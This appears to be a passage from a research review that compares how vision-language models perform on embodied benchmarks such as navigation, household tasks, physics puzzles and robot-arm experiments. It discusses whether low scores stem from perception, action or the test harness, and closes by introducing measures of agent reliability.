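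The benchmark's interaction statistics are harder to interpret. They include how often each agent attempted an interaction and the share of those attempts that could work. Multiplying the two gives the number of valid interactions per 100 actions.

| Agent | Interactions, % of actions | Valid, % of interactions | Valid per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.06 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.46 | 9.56 | 3.9 |
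| GPT-4o mini | 26.02 | 11.34 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 26.33 | 8.89 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.46 | 10.03 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.03 | 8.60 | 0.9 |
| Humans | 19.44 | 96.81 | 18.8 |

GPT-4o and the random agent attempted interactions about equally often, but GPT-4o's attempts were valid more than three times as often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's attempts were valid about as often as GPT-4o's, but it made so few that it had no more valid interactions per action than the random agent. It still completed 4.49% of the object tasks, while the random agent completed none, presumably because more of Gemini's valid interactions were ones the task needed.

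A model can choose "pick up" too early because it misjudges the distance or because it ignores the rule that the object must be close. The statistics can't separate these causes, but asking the model how far away the object was each time it tried would help.

### Models that read the screen and still lose

In VS-Bench's recognition test, all 15 models identified at least 67.8% of the elements, and o3 did best with 84.9%. Xu and colleagues call this competent perception. Yet four of these models had average returns lower than a random policy's.

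In some games, models that recognized the elements accurately still played badly. GPT-4.1 identified 92.6% of the elements in Knights Archers Zombies, slightly more than o3's 90.1%, but it killed no zombies, while o3 had the best score of any model. In Overcooked, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest recognition accuracy of the 15 models but was one of the four that never put an onion in a pot. Llama 3.2 identified 94.3% of the elements in the MPE game but scored −29.6 when it played.

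Xu and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, which allows a closer comparison. Its recognition score was almost the same in both cases (81.1% with reasoning, 80.5% without), but its average return was well above the random policy's with reasoning and about equal to it without. The extra reasoning evidently improved how the model used what it saw, not how well it recognised objects.

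Poor recognition may still have contributed to the lowest scores. Llama 3.2 and Grok 2 Vision had the two lowest recognition accuracies and the two lowest average returns. Across all 15 models, the correlation between recognition and return is about 0.6. If a decision depends on four elements and the errors are independent, a model with 67.8% accuracy gets all four right only 21% of the time (0.678⁴).

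A player must also anticipate what the others will do, a skill separate from seeing and acting. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking models to predict other players' next actions. Random guesses were right 23.0% of the time, compared with 26.2% for Grok 2 Vision, 26.4% for Llama 3.2 and 46.6% for o3. Weak prediction may explain part of the low returns, but a robot working alone in a kitchen needs this skill less.

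Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the images directly by replacing them with written descriptions in a board game, a card game and a video game. The models did slightly better with text but remained far below the oracles, so misreading the images explains only a small part of their shortfall. However, the experiment used only the reasoning models, none of which scored below random on average, so it doesn't show whether written descriptions would have lifted Llama 3.2 or Grok 2 Vision above random.

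DeepPHY tries to remove the difficulty of locating objects. It lays a grid over the PHYRE scenes and numbers the removable blocks in I-PHYRE, where a model then only has to name a block and a time. Most models started above random in I-PHYRE, but most finished below it. Models that couldn't read the puzzles would have done badly from the start, so the trouble lay in how they used their failed attempts, which may include misreading what happened in them.

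### Right answers about tasks that the model can't do

*Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares answering questions about household tasks with carrying them out. One of its automatically built benchmarks has 220 tasks in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. A program checks whether the agent completed each task, and a question then tests understanding of the recorded attempt.

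GPT-5.5 completed 83.2% of the tasks and answered 73.6% of the questions correctly. People completed 97.7% of the tasks and answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku completed 5% of the tasks but answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. Three models completed no tasks but answered 55.9%, 46.8% and 22.7% of the questions correctly.

A score of 55.9% is more than twice the chance level if the questions have four options, but only slightly above it if they have two. People did only slightly better than GPT-5.5, so the questions may be too difficult or ambiguous to separate good observers from very good ones.

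Jiang and colleagues also report how often a model both completed a task and answered its question correctly. If the two were unrelated, GPT-5.5 would do both in 61.3% of the tasks (0.832 × 0.736), and it did both in 61.4%. For people, the expected figure is 72.4% and the actual figure is 71.8%. A correct answer therefore gave almost no indication of whether the agent had completed that task, so question scores are a poor substitute for testing actions directly.

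The strongest model was not clearly worse at acting than at seeing. Jiang and colleagues also built six sets of questions about recorded scenes from robots, cars and drones, on which GPT-5.5 scored 57.7 and people scored 85.9. That 28-point gap is nearly twice the gap in completed household tasks. The scenes and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model can evidently complete most of its household tasks and still be well behind people at spatial questions.

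### What happens without the images

Some embodied tests hardly require vision. In 2025, researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on four sets of simulated tasks, with and without images. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o mini, images | GPT-4o mini, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks based on ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
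| Household tasks in the Habitat simulator | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Without images, GPT-4o completed five more of the 300 ALFRED-based tasks, a difference well within noise. GPT-4o mini completed 22 more, which is barely significant (p ≈ 0.05) but suggests that the images weren't helping it. On navigation tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o lost more than two thirds of its successes without images, and its success rate on the longest tasks fell from 55% to zero.

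Models can do the household tasks without images because the text contains so much information. The prompt lists the available skills, each of which carries out a large part of a task, and the simulator reports whether an action succeeded. A model can work out a sensible order from general knowledge of kitchens and correct itself when an action fails. Removing the simulator's feedback lowered GPT-4o's success by 10 points on the simplest ALFRED-based tasks, far more than removing the images did on the set as a whole. In navigation, each action is a small movement, and the model needs the images to see where it leads. The robot-arm tasks fall in between because their prompts give object positions as text.

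The researchers also sorted 110 of GPT-4o's failed attempts by cause. On the ALFRED-based tasks they attributed 4% of the failures to perception, 41% to reasoning and 55% to planning. On the robot-arm tasks, perception accounted for 33%.

So a high score on the household tasks doesn't show that a model can interpret images of a kitchen, and misread images are unlikely to be the main reason for a low score. The navigation result shows only that the navigation tasks require images. A model that fails them with images may have misread the images or chosen the wrong actions.

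### Finding a sofa, reaching it and sitting down

Dividing a task into stages can show where a model given images goes wrong. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models control of a simulated human body in 41 furnished houses. Each model had to find an object such as a sofa or a television, walk up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. Every half second the model chose a simple skill, such as walking a short distance, turning by an angle or sitting down, and separate software produced the movement. Walls stopped the body and it could knock things over, but it couldn't lose its balance, so failures came from the model's choices rather than from clumsy motor control.

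An object counted as in view if it covered at least 100 pixels of the 512 × 512 image, and as reached if the model stopped within 20 centimetres of it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each model got that far. The last column covers only the episodes that involved sitting, 597 of the 1,218.

| Model | Object came into view | Model reported it | Reached it and stopped | Sat on it |
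|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 42.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.7 | 58.1 | 28.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 21.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8 | 51.0 | 20.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 55.1 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9 | 37.8 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Claude 4.8 | 55.7 | 32.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.0 | 44.6 | 5.8 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.1 | 46.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

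The models missed the object more often through poor searching than through poor recognition. Averaged over the nine models, the object never came into view in 39% of episodes, and it came into view but went unreported in another 11%. Li and colleagues conclude that recognition is not the bottleneck. That holds for Gemini 3.1, which reported the object in 93% of the episodes where it came into view, but it fits Claude 4.8 less well, which did so in 59%.

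After reporting the object, models still failed to reach it 68% of the time. In 30% of those failures, the model stopped too far away. In 20%, it got within 20 centimetres but didn't stop, and in 14%, it kept trying to walk while jammed against an obstacle. The strict distance limit doesn't explain much of this. Relaxing the limit to one metre would raise GPT-5.5's success rate only from 13.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.1's from 42.4% to 52.5%.

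Models made similar errors when sitting down. After reaching a seat, they failed to sit on it 71% of the time. In 58% of those failures they sat down on empty air, in 14% they sat on the wrong object or the floor, and in 19% they never tried to sit.

Li and colleagues call the missing ability embodied self-awareness, meaning that a model keeps track of where its body is and what its movements have caused. They contrast it with perception, but judging whether a sofa is 20 centimetres or a metre away also depends on seeing. In their results, most of the models were much better at naming an object than at locating it relative to the body.

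The models also had less information than a person would. They received no signals of touch or posture, and the seat left the camera's view when they turned round to sit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the missing signals may explain some of the failures. They report no scores for people or a random agent, so the test can't show how well a person would do with the same camera, or whether any model scored below chance.

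One experiment suggests that models didn't use all the information available to them in the image. Before a skill ran, the harness separately checked the current view, asking questions such as whether the path was clear or the body had arrived. When Li and colleagues removed this check in 100 episodes with Gemma 4, the model found the object nearly as often (51% of episodes, down from 58%) but reached it in only 2%, down from 27%. Asking a narrow question about the same image evidently caught errors that the model made when it had to plan, remember and choose at once.

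### From a street corner to a route across the city

UrbanGround shows a similar decline over longer distances. Ju and colleagues first asked models about the agent's surroundings, then had them walk to a visible destination, and finally to one several streets away. The models had a map that marked their position but showed no route. The people who built the test completed every task within the same 150-step limit, so the tasks were possible, at least for people who knew the environment.

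| Stage | Lowest score, % | Highest score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is nearby | GPT-5.4, 75.0 | Gemini-3.6-Flash, 93.8 |
| Judging direction | Gemini-3.1-Pro, 23.3 | Claude Opus 5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, 58.3 |
| Exploring briefly to answer a question | Gemini-3.1-Pro, 46.3 | Claude Opus 5, 82.5 |
| Walking to a visible destination | GPT-5.4, 15.0 | GPT-5.6-Luna, 81.3 |
| Walking to one several streets away | six models, 0 | GPT-5.6-Luna, 5.0 |

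Seven of the 12 models scored significantly above chance on direction, and the other five did not. All 12 were much better at recognising things than at identifying their direction, a gap also seen in HumanCLAW.

But neither recognition nor direction scores predicted which models could walk to a visible destination. Gemini-3.6-Flash had the best recognition score and one of the best direction scores, yet it completed only 23.8% of the short routes. GPT-5.6-Luna ranked third from last at recognition and completed the most short routes. Across the 12 models, success on short routes had a correlation of 0.1 with recognition and 0.4 with direction. With so few models, even the larger correlation could be due to chance.

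Ju and colleagues also repeated the tests in different light and weather. At dusk, the models' average accuracy on the questions fell from 66.4% to 56.7%, but their average success on short routes fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. Making the scene harder to see therefore had little effect on navigation. This doesn't settle whether the fault is in seeing or in acting, because many questions depend on reading signs, while a large building remains visible in poor light.

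On long routes, models often moved closer to the goal at first and then lost that progress. GPT-5.5 reached none of its 80 distant destinations. It cut the distance to the goal by at least a fifth at some point in 67.5% of attempts, but finished at least a fifth closer in only 33.8%. On average, its final distance from the goal was 98.9% of its starting distance. Some of the temporary progress means little, since even an agent moving at random will sometimes be closer than where it began, and Ju and colleagues report no random agent for comparison.

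In one attempt, GPT-5.5 found a ramp and crossed a complicated footbridge. In another, it walked straight across a road towards the goal, met an obstacle in the middle and kept pushing forward. It had the right direction both times, but in the second attempt it didn't look for a way round.

Sometimes a model fails because it doesn't know what to look for. *360CityArena* (2026) includes two versions of a landmark search that differ only in whether the agent receives a picture or a written description of the landmark. GPT-5 succeeded in 48% of the searches with a picture and 16% with a description. The routes were the same, so it could evidently walk to many of the landmarks it failed to find from descriptions. People also did worse with descriptions, succeeding in 64% of searches, compared with about 90% with pictures.

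### Which explanation fits which task

The best-supported below-random results suggest that the fault is in acting. In I-PHYRE, the blocks were numbered and most models started above random. In Knights Archers Zombies, GPT-4.1 recognised nearly everything on the screen but made no kills. Bad choices also explain most failures on household tasks where the model picks from a list of ready-made skills, since GPT-4o did as well on these tasks without images. In EmbodiedEval, models made both kinds of error, but the below-random scores in single categories were so close to chance that they can be explained without either.

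Neither faulty seeing nor faulty acting neatly explains the failures at walking through a building or a city, or at sitting on a sofa. The better models usually recognise the object but lose track of its distance, its direction, or whether they have reached it. In NaviTrace, the test of paths drawn on photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it was given the goal's position. But accurate information is not always enough. In the lockbox experiment, o1 solved no more trials with a written list of the joints' positions than with images.

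The same method would work for long routes. UrbanGround does not give models the remaining distance. If testers gave a model the distance and direction to its destination at every step and it began to reach the destination, its main difficulty would have been keeping track of where it was. If it still pushed against the obstacle in the road, the fault would be in how it chose its actions.

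## How much of a low score comes from the model, and how much from the test setup?

Telling a model how far it is from its destination changes the harness but not the model. In 2026 several groups tried changes of this kind, and some scores rose by tens of percentage points. In other comparisons, a stronger model replaced a weaker one in the same harness, and scores rose by almost as much.

### Answers that never become actions

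The harness has to find an action in whatever the model writes. If a model writes "I'll head for the kitchen" when the harness is set up to read an option number, the harness may find no action and waste the step. Harnesses also usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply, so a reasoning model can reach the cap while it is still reasoning and give no answer.

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) counts unreadable answers separately from bad ones and shows that many answers can be lost this way. In one test, models chose a driving action from images of a simulated road. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, Kimi-K2.6 ran out of space in 64% of its replies and Kimi-K3 in 60%. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and a request for structured output, the losses fell to 28% for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.7% for Kimi-K3, so the setup had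 caused nearly all of Kimi-K3's missing answers. Qwen2-VL-2B, a much smaller model, gave unreadable answers on 54.4% of its steps when flying a simulated drone, which its success rate alone would not show.

Even a low rate of unreadable answers can push a model's score below random if the test setup ends an attempt at the first one. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unreadable and a task takes 20 steps. Only 36% of attempts get to the end (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A model that would otherwise succeed 25% of the time then succeeds about 9% of the time, less often than a random agent with a 10% success rate.

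Unreadable answers can also raise a score. When a model gave no usable action, de Curtò and colleagues' software slowed the vehicle down. In their driving simulator, a policy that always slowed down crashed in 3.1% of episodes, compared with 78.1% for random actions and 37.5% for a script with access to every car's position. A model that never produced a readable answer would therefore have appeared to drive much more safely than either. The researchers logged these automatic actions separately and did not credit them to the models.

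A random policy avoids most of these problems. It picks actions from a list, so the harness can always parse its choices, and it doesn't use images or history, so missing ones don't affect its score. It still has the same step budget as the model, and the simulator can still reject its choices.

Testers can see where a model lost points by recording how each attempt ended. *RoboQuest* (2026) tests six leading models as robot controllers in a shared harness. It distinguishes between correct submissions, wrong submissions, stops, answers in words where the task required an action, and attempts that ran out of decisions.

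### Prompts, step budgets and history

A prompt can leave out something that the model needs. *Learn from Move* (2026) added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions for two tasks seen from the agent's own viewpoint. One was an instruction to explore the environment first, and the other was a statement that the view was egocentric. On the same 50 episodes per task, the model's success rate rose by 26 percentage points on one task and 20 on the other.

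Those gains don't show whether the prompt or the model was at fault. GPT-6 Astra could evidently explore, so its first score understated its ability. But it could have worked out what kind of view it had by moving and watching what changed, and it often didn't do this without being prompted.

The type of observation can matter even more. In the two-dimensional mazes of *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), models solved 6 of 150 episodes when they received only images, while the same models solved 27 of 45 under the study's baseline protocol. The study deliberately used the least informative type of observation for its main results, and the paper warns against reading them as a general measure of ability.

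Step budgets also lower the scores of strong models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that on 120 tasks with a simulated robot arm, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 57.1% with the standard step budget and 69.2% with ten times as many steps. Even with the standard budget, it beat the best listed system trained for robot control, which scored 42.9%.

SpatialWorld, the benchmark that combines eight simulators, allows the model 2*g* + 10 steps on a task that took the annotators *g* actions. A task that took them 25 actions therefore allows 60 steps, but the harness gives the model only the latest 30 turns of history. By the end of a 60-step attempt, that history no longer includes the first half. Gao and colleagues tried other history lengths on some of the tasks, and the best length varied from model to model.

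The best of the 15 models tested, GPT-5, completed 17.4% of the tasks. It scored 36.4% on simple 3D games and 14.4% on tasks set in homes and streets. On average, the models completed 50.2% of the tasks that only involved handling an object, such as switching on a device, but 4.2% of those that also required navigating to find it. A map and a better memory should help most with the tasks that require both.

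### Adding a map, a memory and a route planner

*EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that builds a 3D map from depth readings and the camera's position as the agent moves. The harness shows the model this map from above, with the agent's past route and unexplored places marked. The model chooses which images and locations to save, and it moves by pointing to a place on the map. A separate program then plans the route and carries it out.

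Du and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B in this harness on two of SpatialWorld's household simulators. The table shows its success rates, in percent, alongside those of models run in SpatialWorld's native harness.

| Model | Harness | AI2-THOR | ProcTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Native | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | EmbodiedBrain | 86.1 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | Native | 16.1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Native | 76.8 | 57.5 |

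The first two rows are the clearest evidence that a test setup can lower a model's score, because only the harness changed. But the last row shows that a stronger model can do well in the native harness, without a map or a planner.

There is no single answer to how much of Qwen3.8-27B's failure came from the harness and how much came from the model. On AI2-THOR, the new harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 76.8 points, and replacing Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-6.1 Sol raised the score by 67.5. Together, these gains exceed the 90.7 points available, so they must overlap. GPT-6.1 Sol evidently doesn't need much of the help that Qwen3.8-27B does. Du and colleagues did not run GPT-6.1 Sol in their new harness, so we can't tell how much that would have raised its score.

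Removing parts of the harness one at a time on ProcTHOR showed how much each one mattered. The model's success rate fell most, from 64.6% to 22.8%, when it had to move by fixed commands instead of pointing to a destination. Success fell to 48.0% without the bird's-eye map and to 52.8% when written notes replaced the visual memory. Leaving the agent's past route off the map lowered success by 7.9 points.

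Pointing helps partly because the planner handles the movement. Once the model has picked a place, it no longer has to judge each turn or steer around a table. A random agent would benefit too, since it would travel to distant places instead of undoing its own steps as it does in a corridor. Du and colleagues report no random policy, so the size of that benefit is unknown. EmbodiedEval's random score is no substitute because it comes from a different harness.

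On EmbodiedEval, Qwen3.8-27B in the new harness completed 54.57% of tasks, compared with 25.00% for GPT-4o in the original one. The gain was largest on tasks that involve objects or people, where success rose from 10.57% to 43.90%. Both the model and the harness changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that at least 39% of the tasks GPT-4o failed are feasible for some combination of model and harness.

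Du and colleagues sorted 160 of the many failures that remained with the new harness, 40 from each of four types of task. The model picked the wrong object or place in 38.8% of them and searched or planned badly in 35.6%. In tasks that involved objects or people, 32.5% of the failures happened at the last step, after the model had identified the right target.

### Fourteen models with four actions

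In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead gave models as little help as possible. In the basic version, a model can request a first-person image, move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. It gets no map, no depth readings and no signal when it bumps into something. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 models this way on 100 episodes from each of six benchmarks. Two involve following written directions, three involve finding an object, and one involves answering questions about a building.

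The table gives success rates in percent. The trained systems learned from navigation data, and their developers tested them on the full benchmarks instead of 100 episodes.

| Benchmark | Lowest of 14 models | Highest of 14 models | Best trained system | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE (directions) | GPT-5.6 Luna, 38.0 | Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0 | 77.4 | 94 |
| RxR-CE (directions) | GPT-5.6 Luna, 29 | GPT-6 Astra, 89 | 76.5 | 83 |
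| HM3D v1 (objects) | GPT-5.6 Luna, 53 | GPT-6 Astra, 81 | 79.1 | 85 |
| HM3D v2 (objects) | GPT-5.5, 65 | GPT-6 Astra, 91 | 83.0 | 89 |
| MP3D (objects) | GPT-5.6 Luna, 41 | Claude Opus 5.5, 69 | 58.9 | 71 |
| HM-EQA (questions) | Qwen3.8-Max, 52 | Claude Opus 5.5, 81 | 76.7 | 87 |

General-purpose models had the highest score on every benchmark, and on two of them they beat the human tester. The human scores come from one person, so a difference of a few points means little. Developers may also have trained some of the models on these benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues could not check. Still, the best models scored well with a bare interface, while others scored less than half as much in the same conditions, so the gap must come largely from the models.

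Extra help raised the weakest models' scores the most. Zhou and colleagues added a program that suggests nearby waypoints, so that the model picks a place to go instead of making small movements. On R2R-CE, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5% to 43% and GPT-5.5 from 46% to 67%, while Claude Opus 5.5 barely changed (82.3% to 83.7%). Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88.0% when it could choose between waypoints and small movements and also had tools that estimate its position and build a map.

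A harness can also lower a strong model's score. Two older navigation systems, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, use a fixed procedure to decide when to query the model and how to use its answer. With GPT-5.5, they did slightly better than the minimal interface. With Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 62%, compared with 83.0% when the model ran its own loop. That 21-point gap over 100 episodes is well beyond noise. By contrast, replacing the developer's own agent software with a simple open-source loop changed scores by at most about eight points in either direction, which could be chance.

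Some of the remaining failures came from the scoring. The rules count a search as successful only if the agent stops within a metre of a marked viewing position, and some scenes contain suitable objects that nobody had marked. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 63 of its 300 object searches, and in 39 of those the target appeared to be in view at the end, according to a review of the recordings. This number is a rough estimate of how many failures the rules explain, because an agent can see an object without having reached it, and an AI model did much of the review.

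When Zhou and colleagues put the minimal agent on a real four-legged robot, the thin interface caused new problems. The software reported the movement the model had requested, not the one the robot had made, so after an incomplete turn the agent could set off in the wrong direction. The agent also did not account for the robot's body behind the camera, and it sometimes turned too early and wedged the robot's rear in a doorway.

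### Asking for more reasoning

Telling a model to think harder is the easiest change to make to a harness, but it can lower the model's score. *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested six models that navigate through photographs of real buildings. It ran each model with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and with and without an instruction to reflect on its progress. It also compared two kinds of memory, a written summary of past actions and a written map.

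On routes with detailed directions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the summary memory succeeded 27.5% of the time. Instructing it to reason step by step lowered this to 21.0%, and instructing it to reflect as well brought it back to 25.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 200 routes, and with that many the first drop could be chance (p ≈ 0.16). With the map memory, using both instructions lowered success from 26.0% to 14.0%, which is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.004). GPT-5 with the summary memory barely changed, scoring 38.5% without the instructions, 36.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 38.5% with both.

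Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned mostly about the current view and neglected their history, even when prompted to use it. Loops accounted for 106 of the 131 errors they analysed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The history nearly always fitted into the model's input, so lack of space can't explain most of these loops.

The same study also let Qwen2.5-VL-7B consult a second model when it got into trouble on 25 routes that every open model had failed, and it completed 13 of them. Showing it written examples of common failures instead helped with only three or four. The advice may have been good, but it was also well timed, because the navigator could ask for help when it was heading badly wrong or entering the wrong region. A robot in an unfamiliar building wouldn't normally know when that was happening.

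### When the robot has to use its hands

In most household simulators, "pick up" is a single command, and the software does the gripping. In *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead controls a robot arm by setting the positions of its joints. The benchmark has 35 science experiments in a simulated laboratory, such as measuring the resistance of a hidden resistor or the concentration of an acid. The agent sees the bench through three cameras and has to choose a method, take the readings and submit a result with supporting evidence.

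Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. The other four models succeeded on 8.6% or less, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed none of them. Accurate depth readings and a program that plans collision-free movements changed success rates by at most ten percentage points.

To find the source of the difficulty, the researchers took over different parts of the work in five of the experiments. The last row comes from a larger set of 27 and does not require a laboratory bench. All figures are success rates in percent.

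| What the agent still has to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate the equipment and read the instruments | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Read the instruments only | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Calculate the result from written readings | 96 | 96 | 100 |

The models knew the physics, and a handout with the procedure didn't help them. For every model tested, at least 62% of the failed runs were caused by errors in operating the equipment, such as parts slipping from the gripper, tipping over or ending up in the wrong place. The tasks were possible, since the researchers' reference programs solved the 30 measurement tasks through the same interface without access to the hidden values.

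Other tests of leading models on robot arms found the same weakness. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 third and GPT-6 Astra fourth on the RoboColiseum leaderboard, which includes systems trained for robot control. But all four general-purpose models it tested did worse at general manipulation than at following instructions or spatial reasoning. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) also found GPT-6 Astra better at interpreting a goal than at reliably carrying out complex physical actions.

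Strong models now learn from failed attempts, which many of the models in DeepPHY did not. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 18 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as inserting a key or stacking blocks. Between attempts, each system could revise its own notes and code. The systems' average scores, which include partial credit, ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 on the first attempt and from 0.10 to 0.84 after up to 17 more rounds. GPT-6 Astra eventually solved 15 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

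More attempts would help even a system that learned nothing, so Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on six tasks without any record of earlier rounds. In the last three of the six rounds, it succeeded in 3 of 36 attempts, compared with 15 of 36 when it kept its records. Most of its late successes therefore depended on the records the harness had saved. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of workspace and hardly improved, so the benefit also depended on the model's ability to use those records.

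### Artefact of the setup or limit of the model?

With EmbodiedBrain, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 9.3% to 86.1% without any change to the model. The native harness had hidden a great deal of ability, but EmbodiedBrain also added abilities, since a program drew the map and planned the routes. The rise therefore doesn't show that the low score was entirely an artefact of the test setup. In the laboratory, the software could raise DeepSeek's score from 0% to 80% by operating the equipment, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek could have operated it.

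Some changes to the test harness, such as a higher token cap, a readable answer format or a plain statement of the viewpoint, let a model show what it can already do. Scores from before these changes underrate the model, and a below-random score that disappears after them was an artefact of the test setup. Other changes, such as adding a route planner or a gripping routine, do part of the task for the model. The new score then measures the model and the software together, while the old score was a fair measure of the model without that software.

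The evidence that low scores reflect real limits in the models comes from comparisons that used the same harness. GPT-5 completed 16.1% of the AI2-THOR tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 76.8%, both in the native harness. In a different kind of test, De Curtò and colleagues gave the same road images to six open models and to an ordinary image-processing program they had written. The program estimated the distance to the car ahead with an average error of nine centimetres, while the best model's average error was more than six metres. The images contained enough information to estimate the distance, so poor images don't explain the models' errors.

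The evidence suggests that both the models and the test setup contributed to the older low scores. EmbodiedEval and SpatialWorld understated what models could achieve with better tools, and the models of that time needed those tools more than the best current ones do.

### Has any leading model of late 2026 scored below random?

No published result up to early December 2026 appears to show GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or another leading model of the period scoring below a random policy on an embodied task. Among models released in 2026, Gemini-3.1-Pro came closest. It scored below guessing on UrbanGround's direction questions, but the difference was well within noise.

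A smaller open model, Gemma 4, did score below random. De Curtò and colleagues had it choose an intention for a simulated rover once a second, such as stopping or moving left, while a separate controller did the steering. The rover reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs with Gemma 4, in 14 with random intentions, and in 23 when the controller worked alone. Gemma 4 chose to stop on 81.6% of its steps, which left the rover short of the goal. All 4,225 of its replies were readable, so unreadable answers did not cause the low score.

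Gemma 4 succeeded in 8 of 25 situations and the random agent in 14, a difference that gives p = 0.15 on Fisher's exact test. A paired test could be stronger because both agents faced the same situations, but at best, if the random agent succeeded everywhere Gemma 4 did, p would be 0.03. The result is suggestive evidence about one model in one simulator.

The lack of below-random results for leading models is weak evidence that they beat a random policy, because few recent tests made that comparison. The published results for SpatialWorld, EmbodiedBrain, the 14 models with the minimal interface and the 18 two-armed tasks include no random policy. EmbodiedLab has a partial substitute, the best fixed answer submitted without doing the experiment. This answer would be accurate enough in 4% of cases on average, but it would fail the benchmark's check for evidence.

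The lack of a random baseline often doesn't matter for the best models, because a random policy is very unlikely to reach the destination in a set of written directions 83% of the time. It matters more for low scores. Qwen3.5-4B succeeded on 5% of R2R-CE routes with small movements, and without a random baseline we can't tell whether that is better than chance.

These newer tests also leave little room for below-random scores, because random actions would almost never complete a titration or insert a key. None of the studies in this section reran DeepPHY's I-PHYRE puzzles or its pool game, where the largest shortfalls appeared. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 improved over repeated attempts, which is a reason to expect them to beat the random policy there. Running them on those puzzles, with a random agent in the same harness, would test that.

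## Does a model act consistently, and does it know when it has failed?

A success rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again. Suppose two household robots each have a 60% success rate on 100 chores. The first completes the same 60 chores every time and always fails the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of completing each chore on every attempt.

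If the owner asks for the same chore five days running, the second robot, which has a 60% chance of success each time, succeeds on all five days with a probability of 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The first robot succeeds every time if the chore is one of the 60 it can do, and never otherwise. Its owner can learn which chores to give it, while the second robot's owner has to check the result every day. The second robot does better if one success in five tries is enough. It would complete about 99% of the chores at least once (1 − 0.4⁵), compared with 60% for the first robot.

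### What reliability means

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four properties and proposes 12 measures of them. Its definitions come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Property | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | How far each task is from a 50% success rate over repeated runs |
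| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes, such as a reworded instruction or a failing tool? | Success rate after the change divided by success rate before it, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Chance of breaking a rule, multiplied by the severity |

Their formula for the consistency of outcomes over *T* tasks is

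*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task *t*. The first robot gets 1, the highest score, and the second gets (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. With only five runs per task, though, the second robot would average about 0.23, because some chores would go well or badly five times in a row by luck. Low scores from a handful of runs are therefore hard to tell apart from pure chance.

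An agent that fails every task every time also gets a consistency score of 1. A random agent would do well on robustness to rewording, since it ignores the instruction. These measures mean little unless they are reported with the success rate.

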